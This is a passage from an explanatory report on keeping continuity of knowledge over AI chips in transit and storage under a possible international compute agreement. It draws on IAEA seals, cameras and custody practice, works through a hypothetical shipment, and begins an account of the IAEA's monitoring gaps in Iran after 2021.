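# Continuity of knowledge over AI chips in transit and storage, and how to recover it after a break

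## What is continuity of knowledge, and why would an AI chip agreement need it?

Continuity of knowledge is a term from nuclear inspection. Inspectors have it when they have verified what a container or room holds and have had good grounds ever since to believe that the contents are still there and unchanged. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep declared nuclear material in peaceful use, depends on it because its inspectors cannot be everywhere at once.

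An international agreement to limit advanced AI would meet the same difficulty if it worked by tracking AI chips. These chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Under existing proposals, chips would move between sites and some would be stored switched off, and verifiers would have to decide how far to trust an old inventory. No such agreement is in force, so for chips there are only published designs. The practical experience comes from nuclear safeguards, including the IAEA's loss of continuity of knowledge over parts of Iran's nuclear programme after 2021.

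### A verified container under seal

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses the phrase "continuity of knowledge" to define the tools that preserve it, though it has no entry for the phrase itself. Containment means the physical features of a building, container or piece of equipment that stop anyone from reaching or moving the items inside without detection. Surveillance means gathering information through an inspector's own observation or recording devices such as cameras. Safeguards staff usually refer to the two together as "containment and surveillance".

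Suppose a store holds a steel container of plutonium oxide. An inspector weighs it, measures the radiation coming through its wall to work out how much plutonium it holds, and records the result. She then closes the lid with a seal, a uniquely identified device that shows whether anyone has opened the container but doesn't stop them from opening it. Some months later, a colleague examines the seal, the way it is fastened and the container itself. The IAEA requires all three checks because someone could cut a hole in the container's base and leave the seal intact. If he finds nothing wrong, he can rely on the first measurement instead of repeating it.

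The purpose of the seal is to avoid repeated measurement. Without it, the colleague could not know what had happened in his absence and would have to measure everything again at every visit. Nuclear accounting also lets facilities carry figures forward in this way. A facility can report a batch of material under the code "tagged" when the figures come from an earlier measurement at the same place that nobody has repeated, or "labelled" when the earlier measurement took place somewhere else.

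That bookkeeping is called accountancy, and the IAEA treats it as the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as its complement. Accountancy establishes how much material a defined area holds and how that amount changes over a defined period. The plant operator keeps the records, the state reports them, and the agency checks them independently. A seal does not measure the plutonium in a container. It only helps show that an earlier figure still holds, so continuity of knowledge can never be better than the verification it started from. If someone had slipped a dummy into the container before the first visit and the inspector missed it, inspectors relying on the intact seal would repeat her mistake for years. Inspectors sometimes seal material they have not yet measured, to "freeze" it, but this only preserves the chance to measure it later.

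The two things inspectors mainly fear are diversion and substitution. For nuclear material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA defines diversion as removal from peaceful activities for use in weapons "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase matters, because it spares inspectors from having to prove what the material was for. For chips, diversion would be the removal of declared chips to an undeclared place or use. Substitution is the replacement of a declared chip by another chip or by a dummy. (In the glossary the word has a different, legal sense, a swap of materials that the agency has agreed to. Replacement with dummies appears there among the methods of concealment, next to false records, tampering with seals and cameras, and borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection.)

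When a seal is damaged, inspectors can no longer rely on the earlier measurement without new checks. An event that has this effect on one or more earlier findings is called a break, and the time between the last reliable observation and the next one is the monitoring gap. A damaged seal is not by itself evidence of theft. Seals get broken by accident and in emergencies, and the IAEA is explicit that an anomaly in containment or surveillance does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. Inspectors settle that question by verifying the material.

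### What the confidence rests on

In the example the seal was either sound or it was not. Real cases are less tidy, and Bean, Blair and Pickett (2014), in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions with Confidence*, treat confidence in continuity as something that comes in degrees. The three worked at Purdue University and at the Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories in the United States. They separate attaining continuity, which happens at the first verification, from maintaining it afterwards, and they describe confidence as a function of several factors:

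- the time since the measurement
- surveillance of the item's attributes
- authentication of the information
- what is already known about how the systems can fail
- the number and type of data collections

Continuity of knowledge weakens over time, because equipment ages and an adversary has longer to tamper with it. A seal checked yesterday is therefore stronger evidence than one last checked two years ago. Monitoring also matters. Continuity of knowledge may be stronger for a container that several instruments have monitored for a year than for one left unmonitored for a week.

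Surveillance of attributes means continuing to watch features that should not change, such as an item's position or weight. Authentication means verifying that the evidence about an item is genuine. An inspector looking at a camera's footage, for example, has to know that it came from that camera and that nobody has altered it. For digital equipment, the IAEA gets much of this assurance from certified authentication algorithms.

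If a camera model is known to lose power in the cold, an hour of missing footage in January has a plausible innocent explanation, but an adversary who knows about the fault also knows when a gap is unlikely to raise suspicion. The IAEA collects "state of health" data from its equipment partly to notice failure or tampering early enough to respond. The number and type of data collections both matter, because two seals of the same design may share a weakness, while a seal and a camera probably do not. The IAEA normally applies dual measures where the material would be hard to verify again, which is sensible because preserving a measurement justifies more effort when it would be harder to repeat.

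Cost also led these laboratories to take up the subject. *A New Look at Continuity of Knowledge*, by Blair, Baldwin and colleagues, starts from the expectation that the spread of nuclear power, along with wider inspection duties, will strain the agency's resources. A chip inspectorate (the body that verifies the agreement, whether international or made up of the parties' own inspectors) would face the same strain from the start and would have no equipment installed.

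### Why chips would travel and lie in storage

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a detailed draft of a chip agreement. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a human extinction threat. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a computation) and monitors runs above 10^22. The coalition enforces these limits through the chips, on the grounds that frontier training needs thousands of them and that they are expensive and specialised.

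Chips are counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Any set of co-located or networked chips above 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a facility declared by the host, the party that has the chips on its territory or in its custody. Parties would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. The register would give the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnects, along with serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. Each party would update it at least every 90 days.

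This would mean moving many chips. Large data centres could stay where they are under inspection, but Scher and colleagues expect that owners of smaller clusters may have to ship them to a bigger site and use them remotely. They add that the receiving sites may first need more capacity, so some chips would presumably wait in a warehouse. New chips would be monitored from fabrication, through shipping, to installation at a declared facility. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off and inspectors would continually verify that they stayed off, so those chips would effectively be in storage.

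Under the draft, a broken, surplus or decommissioned chip counts as a working one until the coalition's technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. If a host could remove a chip from the register just by calling it broken, that would be the easiest way to evade the agreement. The rule also means that a growing pile of scrap needs the same care as working chips.

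A party must give at least 14 days' notice before transferring chips, whether within a country or across a border, and the technical body must approve the transfer before it starts. Inspectors may observe it. For international transfers, the sender and receiver coordinate routing, custody and receipt with the technical body. Emergency transfers for safety or security can go ahead at once, but the party must report them as soon as practicable. The technical body then verifies that the transfer happened as reported.

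These provisions leave a gap, because a register updated every 90 days doesn't show what happens to the chips between updates. The natural way to fill it is with a custody record, a signed sequence of who held the chips, where and when. Under the draft, however, the technical body "may require" such records but doesn't have to, and inspectors have an opportunity to watch a transfer but no duty to do so. A domestic shipment could therefore comply fully even if no inspector saw it and nobody signed for it along the way. The articles on consolidation and chip use don't mention seals, though the chip-use article has an open-ended list of methods that includes tamper-proof cameras. The commentary also cites the IAEA's more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras as precedent. The consolidation article doesn't set out what inspectors should do if they lose track of a consignment for two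 days. The IAEA has at least a clerical check for this. It matches each reported shipment of nuclear material with the corresponding receipt and sends states the results twice a year.

Mauricio Baker made a related proposal in 2023, in a study of lessons from nuclear arms control for AI treaties. Chips would be lawful only at declared sites or in transit between them, and transit would have a time limit. The limit would let inspectors notice a late arrival without following the lorry.

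All of this is only a proposal. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, leave much of the technical detail to unwritten annexes, and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The draft is useful as a worked example of what inspectors would have to do under a serious agreement, and they would probably face most of the same storage and transport problems under a different text.

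### Five claims about a stock of chips

"We know about these chips" is too vague a statement to verify or to lose. It contains at least five claims:

1. All the declared chips are present.
2. Each is the same chip that inspectors recorded.
3. Nobody has opened or altered any of them.
4. Nobody has used any of them.
5. No undeclared chips exist beside them.

The claims need different evidence. A head count can only support presence, because a host that has replaced 50 chips in the racks with 50 others will pass it. Recognising each chip individually establishes both identity and presence, and it also stops a host from passing with chips borrowed from another site for inspection day. But the right chip may still have the wrong firmware. That matters particularly for the draft, because Scher and colleagues hope that mechanisms built into chips will one day report or restrict how their owners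 use them, and someone with soldering tools and a week of undisturbed access would have a good opportunity to disable such a mechanism.

Whether the chips are being used is also a separate question, because a sealed server cabinet with live power and a network cable can run computations without anyone breaking the seal. Chips in storage therefore need both a seal on the door and some assurance that no power reaches the hardware.

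The first four claims concern whether a chip register is correct, while the last, that there are no undeclared chips, concerns whether it is complete. Seals provide no evidence for that last claim. The IAEA learned a similar lesson in the early 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in states whose declared facilities it was already inspecting. In 1993 it began to strengthen its ability to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This work led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and more information in the states that accept it. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They consider it a significant challenge for their scheme to provide confidence that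 no party is running a secret project on undeclared chips. The draft also lets sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside declared facilities, so there would always be lawfully held chips elsewhere that someone could try to assemble into an illegal cluster.

Keeping the claims separate matters because a break seldom destroys all of them. If the cameras in a warehouse fail for a night while every crate stays sealed, the inspectorate loses one layer of evidence but may still be able to support every claim. If a customs officer cuts the seal on one crate, a recount restores the claim of presence within the hour, but it can't show whether someone altered a chip or swapped it for another of the same model.

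### How chips differ from uranium

Some of the differences between chips and nuclear material make the chip inspector's job easier. Much nuclear material exists in bulk, as powder, gas or solution, and cannot be measured without error. At plants that process it, the books and the physical inventory never quite agree, and the IAEA has to test whether the "material unaccounted for" is small enough for measurement uncertainty to explain. Someone who takes a little at a time can keep the loss within that uncertainty. Chips can be counted exactly. If the register lists 8,000 and the racks hold 7,999, one chip is missing, and measurement uncertainty cannot explain the gap. Chips can also be told apart by their serial numbers and by small physical differences left by manufacturing. The closest nuclear parallel is what the IAEA calls an item facility, such as a store for reactor fuel, where inspectors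 count and identify whole objects and check that each remains intact.

Other differences make verification harder. An inspector with the right detector can measure plutonium's radiation without opening the container, but a chip in a crate gives off nothing comparable. Scher and colleagues note that it is difficult to discern a chip's function and capabilities from the outside, which makes it easier to pass off dummies as real chips.

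Thresholds for nuclear material and chips also measure different things. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. When the IAEA plans how often to inspect, it considers how long it would take to turn diverted material into weapon parts. The draft's figure of 16 H100-equivalents instead marks the cluster size above which monitoring starts, and Scher and colleagues chose it partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find. How much computation chips can do depends on their number multiplied by the time they run. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. If 1,600 of them worked together as efficiently, they would need about a week.

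For storage, the most important difference between chips and nuclear material is that chips can be used and returned with little visible trace. Uranium or plutonium that goes into a bomb does not come back, and fuel that has been through a reactor comes back changed, with gamma radiation that reflects its history. Even after the material has gone, swabs from walls and equipment can reveal what people handled there. Someone could take chips from a warehouse, use them to train a model for a week and return the same chips to their crates, perhaps unaltered, while keeping the model as a file elsewhere. In nuclear terms this resembles misuse more than diversion. The IAEA gives a similar example: an operator puts undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them to make plutonium and takes them out again. There, too, the declared equipment never goes missing, but inspectors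 can use a power monitor on the reactor, and someone may later detect the plutonium in the targets. Evidence that stored chips were not used has to come almost entirely from watching them at the time, and an inspectorate that was not watching cannot expect to recover that evidence afterwards by examining the chips.

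## How are sealed chips kept under watch, and what counts as a break?

Suppose an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues obliges a company to close a small data centre that holds 1,000 H100s in 125 servers of eight. A lorry will drive them for two days to a declared storage site, where they will stay switched off. The chips are worth about $31 million at the draft's 2025 price. By its estimate of their speed, they could reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days if they all ran together. No chip inspectorate exists, so the routine below borrows from nuclear practice and adapts it where chips differ.

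At each stage, inspectors want to know how confident they can still be in the five claims: that all the chips are present, that they are the same chips, that nobody has altered them, that nobody has used them, and that no undeclared chips are with them.

### Counting and packing

Inspectors start while the servers are still in their racks. They count the chips, read each serial number and compare the list with the register. *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, uses "tag" to mean any feature that identifies a particular item, whether it belongs to the item or someone added it. A serial number is the simplest kind of tag but is easy to copy, so the inspectors also enrol the chips, which means recording a physical trait of each one while its identity is still certain. (A later section covers how well this works for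 chips.) They have to enrol the chips before the journey, because a trait recorded afterwards would only identify whichever chip had arrived, even if it had been swapped.

The count supports the claim of presence, and enrolment supports identity. If the inspectors also compare each chip's firmware with the manufacturer's version, they have a starting point for the claim that nobody has altered the chips. The claim of non-use can only cover the time after the servers lose power, since the company was using them lawfully until then. A walk through the building gives some support to the claim that it held no undeclared chips that day.

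The chips are vulnerable during packing because inspectors have identified them but not yet sealed them in crates. A helper could wheel the same server past the inspectors twice, or put a different one in the crate. The IAEA uses cameras and seals during inventory checks partly to ensure that inspectors verify each item exactly once. Here, an inspector would stay with the servers until the lids are on. Each crate holds five servers, or 40 chips, so there are 25 crates. If packing runs into a second day, she can close the half-filled crates overnight with an adhesive seal, a type the IAEA uses only for 24 hours or less.

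The crates need as much thought as the seals. Their walls must show damage, and inspectors should photograph every face. For nuclear containers, the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a laser scanner that maps the dents, pits and cracks in a surface. Comparing a later scan with the first can show that someone cut the container open and welded it shut again. In storage, inspectors can also seal a container to something immovable, so that nobody has to lift it at each visit to check the underside.

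For chips, the crate must also have no hole that a cable could pass through. Forty H100s in complete servers, well above the draft's threshold of 16, need only electricity and a network to run as a cluster. If no cable can get in, an intact seal shows that nobody opened the crate and also supports the claim that nobody used the chips.

### Three kinds of seal

Checking a seal means determining whether it is the one the inspector attached and whether anyone has opened it since. The method differs among the main types of seal.

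The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a copper and brass cap about the size of a coin. The inspector threads a wire around the item and through the base of the seal, then snaps the cap on. At the next visit, according to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the whole seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the random scratches and solder smears inside the cap with images from the day of installation. A forger would have to reproduce the scratches as well as the seal's number. The agency checked over 17,000 passive seals in 2021. Metal seals are cheap and simple, but the inspector leaves the site without knowing the result of the comparison.

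A passive fibre-optic seal replaces the wire with a loop of many plastic strands. Closing the seal fixes the ends of the strands in a random pattern, which the inspector photographs. On a later visit, she shines light into the loop and compares the new pattern with the old one on the spot. The IAEA has also developed a new passive seal that inspectors can verify in the field. It planned to use this seal more widely from 2023 and intends it to eventually replace the copper and brass type. The seal's reader automatically records who attached or checked it, where, and when.

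Electronic seals work continuously. The model that the IAEA described in 2011 sends a pulse of light round a fibre loop about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. The agency knew of no way to splice the fibre between two pulses. If someone opens the housing, the seal erases the cryptographic keys that authenticate its data, so it can no longer produce a valid record. The main batteries last two years. Inspectors can chain up to 32 of these seals together, enough for all 25 crates once they are in the store.

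Testers have shown that people can defeat seals, and NTI's reading list includes a 2002 Los Alamos National Laboratory analysis of such results. The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises. So an intact seal is good evidence, but an inspectorate that relied on it alone would be taking a risk with $31 million worth of chips.

Each crate in the consignment gets a metal seal and an electronic seal. Together, the seals let inspectors keep relying on what they have just established about the chips' presence, identity and state, and they support the claim that the chips are not used from this point on.

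### Departure and handovers

When the lorry leaves, the inspectors open the custody record and enter each crate's number, weight and two seal numbers, along with the departure time and the driver's name. The load might change hands three times, from the company to a haulier, then to a second haulier at a depot, and then to the store. At each handover, both sides look at the seals, note their condition and sign.

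Those signatures are weaker evidence than the seals. The people signing mostly work for the host or its contractors, and a driver can't authenticate a metal cap seal by looking at it with a torch. The signatures give modest evidence of presence, for example that 25 crates were at the depot at a certain hour. They are more useful when something goes wrong. If the seals on crate 14 were sound at the depot and one is broken at the store, the inspectorate knows who had the crate in between and for how long. Field-verifiable seals would make these checks much stronger, because each handover would include a real test of the seal, logged automatically.

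The nearest nuclear parallel for deciding who may handle the seals is Sweden's plan for spent fuel, the subject of a Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*. Transport casks will leave an encapsulation plant roughly every day for several decades. Someone has to seal each cask before departure, then check and remove the seal at the underground repository. Sending IAEA inspectors to do all of this would heavily burden the agency, but it currently lets plant operators either apply seals or remove them, not both. An operator who did both could open a cask on the way and reseal it, and no outsider would ever examine the original seal.

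A chip inspectorate would need some arrangement of this kind, because inspectors could hardly attend the packing of every cluster within the draft's 120 days. The company's staff could seal the crates and inspectors could check them at the store, but the seals would then protect a count that only the company had made. For 1,000 chips, it seems worth sending an inspector to the packing and letting company staff do the sealing only for small loads.

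### Arrival and storage

At the store, inspectors count the crates against the custody record, examine each crate and its fibre loop, and read the electronic seals. Within the hour they know whether the log shows an opening. The metal seals take longer because they have to go to a laboratory. The inspectors replace them at once, and nobody opens a crate until the laboratory has reported. If everything is in order, the first four claims are as strong as they were at departure, apart from any remaining doubt about the seals themselves, and no server has to be taken out of its crate.

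IAEA surveillance cameras mostly take still pictures at intervals, which the agency sets well below the shortest time in which someone could remove an item. It wants at least two pictures of any movement, so that inspectors can tell which way the item went. If a forklift driver needs two minutes to get a crate to the door, a picture every 30 seconds would give about four. The IAEA's self-contained camera unit of 2011 could hold up to 150,000 pictures, enough for 52 days at that rate. Cameras can instead record only when something in the view changes. *Containment and Surveillance* (Richter, 2008), a survey of this equipment, reports that this can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20. That would save inspectors a great deal of viewing in a warehouse where nothing should move for months.

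A camera shows crates and people, so its footage supports the claim that the crates are all there. If the footage shows that nobody opened a crate, it also indirectly supports the claims about identity, integrity and non-use. Unlike the seals, the camera also provides evidence that nobody brought other chips into the room and set them up there. That evidence covers only what the camera can see, so claims about the rest of the country need other sources.

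A meter on the building's electricity supply would also help show whether anyone is running the chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so running one crate's worth at full power would take 28 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers. That would be easy to notice in a warehouse that otherwise powers only a few lights and a heater.

### Why the two measures must differ

The IAEA's dual measures for hard-to-reach material have to work independently, so that no single fault or method of tampering can defeat both. The agency's examples are two different types of seal, a seal plus a camera, or two surveillance systems based on different techniques. The consignment has two different types of seal on the road and a seal plus a camera in storage.

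It is easy to overestimate how independent duplicate devices are. The IAEA (2014) says in a guide for states and plant operators that its precautions for keeping unattended equipment running include duplicate sensors, backup batteries and uninterruptible power supplies. A second camera of the same model protects well against one camera breaking down, but both record darkness if the lights fail, and someone who has learned how to fool that model can fool both.

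The most obvious weakness that cameras and seals can share is their power supply. One of the IAEA's camera systems in 2011 could run for about 48 hours without mains electricity, while the electronic seal ran on its own batteries. A three-day blackout at the store would therefore stop the pictures but leave the record of openings complete. If the seals had drawn power from the cameras' supply and had no batteries of their own, the blackout would have stopped both. Metal seals need no electricity. The network box through which both devices report is another possible shared weakness, as is any technician with access to both.

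### Location checks stop where the power stops

Several American proposals and one commercial product more or less have chips report their own location. This might seem a simpler solution, but they are meant for chips in use.

The method with the most support relies on signal delay. A server at a known location sends a challenge to the chip, and the chip signs a reply with a key stored in its hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at no more than about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives over fibre within 10 milliseconds of the challenge, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Several such servers can narrow the area. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network also causes delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found this approach the most promising of those it compared.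 It concluded that a software-only version would be feasible soon and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A chip can answer a challenge only if it has electricity, a network connection and a host computer running the right software. In a sealed crate it has none of these, so it can't reply during transit or storage. The lack of a reply doesn't show whether the chip is still in its crate, because a stolen chip running on an isolated network wouldn't reply either. Wiring up the crates so that the chips could answer would give them the power and network access that storage is meant to take away. A location reply from a chip that the register lists as stored would be a warning, because it would mean someone had switched the chip on.

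The chips could still respond to delay checks before the inspectors shut them down and again if they were ever reinstalled. Their signed replies would be evidence of their identity and rough location. Between those checks, a satellite tracker on each crate would help the inspectorate follow the lorry, but only the seals would give evidence that the chips were still inside the crate.

In early December 2026, US law did not yet require location checks on chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a location verification mechanism on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to report chips that went astray or were tampered with (MeriTalk, *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026 (Asianet Newsable,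 *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill. Even if it did so by the end of the year, the six-month deadline would put the first obligations in mid-2027.

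A related Commerce Department rule on who uses the chips is already in force. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) dates it to 19 November. The rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries.

Nvidia has begun to require tracking software before the law does. On 30 November 2026 it said that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and is a small program on the customer's servers, with no satellite positioning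 and no remote off-switch. Operators can use the results to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) reports that while a server is running, the program collects data including power consumption, temperature and network delay, and the chip signs the data with a certificate it has carried since manufacture.

All of this is meant to catch smugglers, who steal chips to run them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise assesses location verification as a tool for enforcing export controls. For the 1,000 crated chips, location verification would cover the days before and after storage, while seals, cameras and signatures would cover the time in storage.

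### Seven kinds of break

A break means that some earlier finding needs new checks, whatever the cause. The usual causes are mundane. In one case the IAEA describes, someone brought a tool box into an area under surveillance. It blocked the camera's view of certain places and was large enough to hold the nuclear items stored there, so inspectors had to establish the inventory again. Forklifts, plastic sheeting around building work, and staff who unplug a camera by mistake cause similar problems. The agency calls seal failure a common cause of anomalies. All these problems would also arise in a chip store, where a tool box could hold many chips.

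The table applies the definition to the consignment. Each row assumes that the rest of the equipment worked and nothing else went wrong. "Undeclared chips" means those in the store.

| Event | Claims in doubt | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Camera outage in the store, seals intact | No undeclared chips | Present, same chips, unaltered and unused, on the strength of the seals alone |
| Seal broken or missing on arrival | Same chips, unaltered and unused, for the 40 chips in that crate; present, until a recount | All claims about the other 24 crates |
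| Seal number doesn't match the record | As for a broken seal, unless the cause is a clerical mix-up between crates | All claims about the other crates |
| Missed or late handover | Present, same chips, unaltered and unused, for the whole load, until it arrives and the seals pass | All four, once the seals pass |
| Unreadable data | Any claim that only that device supported | Any claim that a second device supports |
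| Data recorded but withheld | The same as for unreadable data, for as long as the host withholds them | Any claim that a second device supports; the others may recover if the data arrive and prove authentic |
| Refused access | All five, from the last reliable observation onwards | What inspectors had established up to that observation; more if seals or cameras report remotely |

A mismatched seal number needs a closer look before anyone draws a conclusion. If the seals recorded for crates 8 and 9 are each on the other crate, somebody probably wrote them down in the wrong order, and the installation photographs can confirm it. A seal whose number appears nowhere in the record is more worrying than a broken seal, because a seal can break by accident, such as when a forklift hits it, but someone has to fit a new one. That could have been a customs officer, and the report later covers what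 customs officers may do to a shipment.

Unreadable and withheld data leave inspectors equally ignorant at first, but a corrupted recording is lost, while one the host has locked away may still exist. If inspectors eventually get that recording and can authenticate it, it may close the gap retrospectively. The claims are suspended in the meantime, so an inspectorate that waits a year for the data goes a year without being able to give a warning. The IAEA tells operators that on-site review of data is part of its verification and that they cannot postpone it.

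How easily a host can withhold data depends partly on whether recordings may leave the facility or the state. For nuclear facilities, the state and the IAEA negotiate this. If recordings may leave, the agency can receive them as the equipment produces them, and the host cannot stop the flow unnoticed. If they may not, inspectors have to travel to the data, and a host that refuses them access keeps them from seeing both the recordings and the crates. A chip agreement should settle this in its first draft. Remote transmission looks like the better default, because pictures of closed crates in a warehouse reveal very little.

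### Three hard cases

**The cameras fail but the seals are intact.** Suppose the cameras in the store go down for a night. The seals are enough to support the first four claims, so for those claims the outage removes a backup but is not a break. The claim that nobody set up other chips in the room then depends on a separate seal on the door or an electricity meter that kept running. If there was neither, the outage is a break for that claim alone.

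Until an inspector or a remote reading confirms that the seals are intact, this is only an assumption, so the store should leave the crates where they are during an outage. The IAEA warns that if a plant keeps operating while the agency's equipment is down, and the material ends up somewhere hard to verify, this may create an anomaly that nobody can ever resolve.

**A seal breaks in full view of a working camera.** A forklift catches the loop on crate 14 and tears it off. The camera has the whole crate in view and takes pictures often enough to show that the lid stayed shut until an inspector arrived an hour later with a new seal. All the claims still hold, so the broken seal does not count as a break in continuity under the definition. When operators have to open an electronic seal in the course of their work, the IAEA already uses the surveillance record to maintain continuity of knowledge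 while the seal is open.

The answer changes if the pictures show a worker lifting the lid and leaning in for a few minutes. They may still establish that no server left the crate, and so that the same chips are still there, but they can't establish what he did with his hands. Someone who wanted to change a server's firmware might need only a small device and a free port, and a camera on the far wall wouldn't show it. The pictures therefore no longer support the claim that nobody altered the 40 chips in that crate. Whether footage can support a claim depends on whether the camera could capture the smallest action that would make the claim false.

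**The lorry arrives six hours late with its seals intact.** In six hours, 1,000 H100s could in principle perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice the draft's threshold for monitoring training. Someone would have to unload the crates, connect 125 servers to more than half a megawatt of power, pack everything up again and leave no mark on 50 seals. A more realistic worry is that six unobserved hours gave a skilled team time to tamper with the seals on one crate.

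But the lorry would have been out of the inspectors' sight for two days even if it had arrived on time. The six-hour delay matters mainly because nobody had planned for it, and the host might have caused it deliberately. That justifies sending all the metal caps to the laboratory before anyone relies on the seals, examining the crate walls carefully, and getting an account from the driver. If the seals pass, the claims stand and the delay is recorded as an irregularity. If one fails, the investigation will start with those six hours. If an agreement treated every late lorry as a break, it would record breaks so often that inspectors would soon stop taking them seriously.

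### Claim by claim, and crate by crate

An all-or-nothing rule fits these cases poorly. Under such a rule, the forklift accident would cancel everything the inspectors knew about 1,000 chips, including 960 in crates that nobody had touched. The rule's advantage is that it leaves nothing to argue about, since a host can't dispute that a seal is broken in the way it can dispute whether a camera had a good enough view. An agreement can keep that advantage by making reporting automatic. The host would report every broken seal and every outage at once, and the inspectorate would decide afterwards which claims had been weakened.

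Richter explains that nuclear inspectors can't express their remaining confidence in a sealed store as a percentage. They can calculate a probability of detecting diversion only where someone measures the material periodically, and sealing a store is meant to avoid those measurements. A chip inspectorate would have to work with a written list instead, showing for each crate which claims still hold, on what evidence and since when.

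Such a list also guards against the main danger of judging breaks one at a time, which is that small ones can add up. Suppose the cameras fail on Tuesday night. The inspectorate notes that the seals still support the first four claims and closes the case. On Friday an inspector finds that the seals on crate 14 are gone, and the last clear pictures of them are from Tuesday afternoon. Working cameras might have supported most of the claims about that crate, but now neither the cameras nor the seals cover the outage. The inspectorate can say nothing about the crate's 40 chips except how many are there now. A host that wanted to get at one crate would try to arrange this sequence, so an outage should stay open in the record until someone has checked every seal relied on to cover it.

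## What did the IAEA lose in Iran after 2021?

Nuclear inspectors in Iran have already experienced several of the breaks that could happen with the crated chips. In 2021 and 2022 the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Centrifuges are spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. In June 2025 the agency also lost track of the enriched uranium. It regards its knowledge of centrifuge production as permanently lost, but it still hopes to establish how much enriched uranium Iran has and where it is.

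### Cameras that kept recording

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement requires. For example, the IAEA could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether.

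The extra monitoring could have ended that day, but the IAEA and Iran's Atomic Energy Organization agreed to keep the equipment running, according to the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). The equipment consisted of cameras, a device at the Natanz enrichment plant that measured enrichment continuously, and a flow meter at the Khondab heavy water plant. The agency serviced it every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency was to use the recordings to recover continuity of knowledge for the whole period.

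In the terms used for the chip store, these were data recorded but withheld, and only Iran could end the wait.

### The damage at Karaj

In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, damaged some of the IAEA's equipment, and the agency lost some of its recordings. Iran let it install replacement cameras in December. The IAEA wrote that it was not certain that the workshop had produced nothing during the six months in between, but it did not claim that Iran had used the gap.

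Karaj was one of several workshops, but the agency wanted to know how many rotor tubes and bellows Iran had made in total. (A rotor tube is the spinning cylinder of a centrifuge, and bellows are flexible joints between sections of the tube.) Uncertainty about Karaj's output made the total uncertain. The agency therefore concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge of Iran's production of these parts since February 2021, even though cameras elsewhere had kept recording.

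The IAEA thought that if Iran returned to the deal and declared its production, inspectors could still check whether the declaration was consistent with the surviving footage and everything else they knew. Suppose Iran declared 1,000 new rotor tubes. Inspectors could have counted the tubes themselves if the record were complete. Because it had a gap, they could only look for contradictions, such as footage of more tubes than Iran had declared, and they would miss a false declaration that had been carefully fitted to the footage.

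After the December repair, Iran also allowed cameras at two new component workshops, at Isfahan and Natanz. By spring 2022 the agency was recording at more places than before, but its record had a gap that it could not fill.

### The cameras come down

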